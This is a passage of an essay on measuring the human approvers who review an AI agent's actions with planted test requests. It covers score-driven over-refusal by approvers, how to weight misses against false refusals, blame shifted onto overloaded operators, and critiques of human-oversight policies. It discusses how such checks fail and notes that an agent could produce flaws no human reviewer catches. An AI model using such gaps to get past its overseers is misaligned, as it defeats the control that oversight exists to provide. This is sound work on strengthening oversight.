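| Performance | −0.01 | 49% |
| Counterproductive behavior | 0.09 | 55% |

Counterproductive behavior includes stealing, working slowly on purpose and breaking rules. All four effects are small, and the last may partly arise because employers with badly behaved staff have more reason to monitor them. That effect also seems to conflict with the fundraising trial, where callers claimed more false pledges after checks appeared to stop. But those checks took money away for one specific kind of cheating, while the meta-analysis combines many kinds of monitoring and misbehavior.

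A near-zero average effect on performance can also hide differences between workplaces. *The Invisible Eye?* (Bhave, 2014) found that call center employees handled calls better when supervisors assessed them more often. Frequent assessment may help, or attentive supervisors may both assess more often and manage better.

Almost none of this research measures whether people catch rare, dangerous requests, so we can't use it to predict how planted tests would affect an approver's miss rate. It is more useful for judging the downsides of monitoring. Ravid and colleagues found no performance gain from monitoring that had no explicit purpose, so an organization has little reason to record approvers' screens all day in case the recordings prove useful. Planting a few test requests a week, announced in general terms and with a stated purpose, would be less invasive, though it would probably still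 cause some stress.

### Refusing more to protect a score

If approvers lose standing for every planted request they miss, the easiest way to score better is to refuse more. Take the approver from earlier who has a sensitivity of 3 and handles 10,000 requests a year, 50 of them bad. Suppose she becomes stricter only because of the tests, moving her cutoff from 2.5 to 1.5:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
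| Planted tests caught | 69% | 93% |
| Real bad requests approved | 15 | 3 |
| Acceptable requests refused | 62 | 665 |

The approver's test score looks much better, but she needlessly refuses about 50 requests for each extra bad one she catches. The company may be happy with that if the bad requests would destroy databases, but she chose it to protect herself and may not know how much the delays hurt the company.

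The obvious remedy is to count needless refusals too, but the weights matter. Write b for the base rate, and suppose a miss costs the company C times as much as a needless refusal. For the score to reflect the company's real costs, the weight on the miss rate divided by the weight on the false refusal rate should be

b × C / (1 − b).

With a base rate of 0.5% and C = 10, this is about 0.05. One percentage point of false refusals should therefore count about 20 times as much as one point of misses, because there are 199 acceptable requests for every bad one. If a miss is 1,000 times as harmful as a false refusal, one point of misses should count five times as much as one point of false refusals. A manager who averages the two rates treats a miss as 199 times as harmful as a false refusal, probably without meaning to.

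Needless refusals are easy to find. Anyone could see in the log that this approver's total refusals had risen from about 96 to 711 a year, and an expert could re-review a sample of them. An approver can also avoid blame by escalating every awkward request to a colleague, so the company should count unnecessary escalations too, especially since they add to the colleague's workload.

Better weights don't remove the problem completely, because managers will pay more attention to one deleted database than to 600 small delays, and approvers will notice. Using scores only for training and workload planning would reduce the pressure to refuse. It would also weaken the incentive to check carefully, since Rahman's scheme works only if checkers gain something from a right answer. A reasonable compromise is to use individual results for feedback at first, and to attach consequences only after many tests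 and an independent review of the misses.

Nobody seems to have measured how much approvers change their refusals when an employer starts scoring them. A company could find out by comparing how often approvers refuse acceptable requests before and after scoring begins, with a group of unscored approvers as a control.

### Blame for an impossible queue

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how people blame the nearest human operator when an automated system fails, even if the operator had little control over it. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, because the operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology and the organization behind it.

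One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where the operators thought an open valve was closed. The light on their control panel showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. An approver who sees an agent's command but not what the command will do is in a similar position.

Scoring could make such blame easier. After an accident, a company could point to an approver's missed tests as evidence that the approver was careless. The law may encourage companies to do this. The IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* notes that if a system causes harm, it will matter how far the overseer followed the instructions.

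Workload data is the best protection. Suppose a company sends an approver 240 requests in a seven-hour shift, and a proper check takes four minutes. Checking them all would take 16 hours, but the approver has only 105 seconds per request. If the company records these figures next to the miss rate, anyone reading the record can see that the approver could not have checked every request properly.

Comparing the approver with equally overloaded colleagues wouldn't reveal this, so the company should set a maximum load in advance, based on how long a good check takes. It should treat misses above that load as failures of its own planning. Those misses would still count toward the estimate of how many bad actions get through.

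Approvers also need a way to challenge individual results. The screen may have left out a fact they needed, or the answer marked as correct may be wrong. Someone outside the approver's chain of command should decide the appeal. Each appeal reveals a test's content, so the company should retire that test afterwards. In the UK, a company that dismisses an approver purely because of an automated score would probably also have to provide the legal safeguards for solely automated decisions.

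How well these protections work depends on who controls them. The company decides how long a proper check takes, and could set it at one minute instead of four. Approvers who fear for their jobs may not appeal. An internal promise not to punish people for missed tests doesn't bind a court, a regulator or an angry customer after a real accident. Worker representatives could help by agreeing to the maximum load and seeing the workload figures regularly.

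The protections are also poorly suited to investigating corruption. An investigator who suspects a bribe needs records with names attached and can't tell the suspect in advance. The company should keep such investigations separate from routine testing, involve few people in them, and open each one only for a specific reason. Otherwise approvers will reasonably suspect that every training exercise is a criminal inquiry.

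### Rules that people cannot meet

Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, makes a more basic objection. He examined 41 policies and argued that people generally can't do the oversight these policies expect of them. The policies may even do harm, because the promise of a human check makes a faulty algorithm seem acceptable and lets agencies and suppliers avoid responsibility for it. Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review the agency's case before it went ahead.

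Mitchell and colleagues cite Green's paper and make a similar complaint about the oversight of AI agents. They argue that official frameworks list what overseers must be able to do but include little about whether people can realistically do it at each decision.

Measuring approvers answers part of this objection, because it can show that the oversight doesn't work. Suppose a company expects 50 bad requests a year and can tolerate 5 getting through. Its approvers must miss no more than 10%. If planted tests suggest that they miss 40%, about 20 bad requests a year will get through, and the company has to reduce the agent's powers or improve the review. It should set the 10% limit before it sees the results, or it will be tempted to decide that 40% is good enough.

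The argument fails if the company keeps the results to itself or chooses easy tests. The company could then advertise "audited human oversight" and make a weak safeguard look stronger than before. An outside auditor who chose the tests and published the results would make this harder, but would need to keep the test requests secret.

Planted tests also cover only mistakes that people know how to recognize. If an agent writes code with a flaw that no expert at the company could find, nobody there can plant a similar flaw as a test. The approvers might score 95% on the tests and still catch none of the flaws that matter most. I think Green's argument is strongest here, and the safest response is to limit what the agent can do, for instance by making its changes reversible.

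Appeal rights, workload data and limits on the use of scores do little to address Green's main concern, because they protect the approver rather than the people the system affects. A low miss rate doesn't show whether an organization should use the system at all. An agent that cuts off welfare payments under an unfair rule would do harm even if its approvers made no mistakes, because they would approve every cut that followed the rule.
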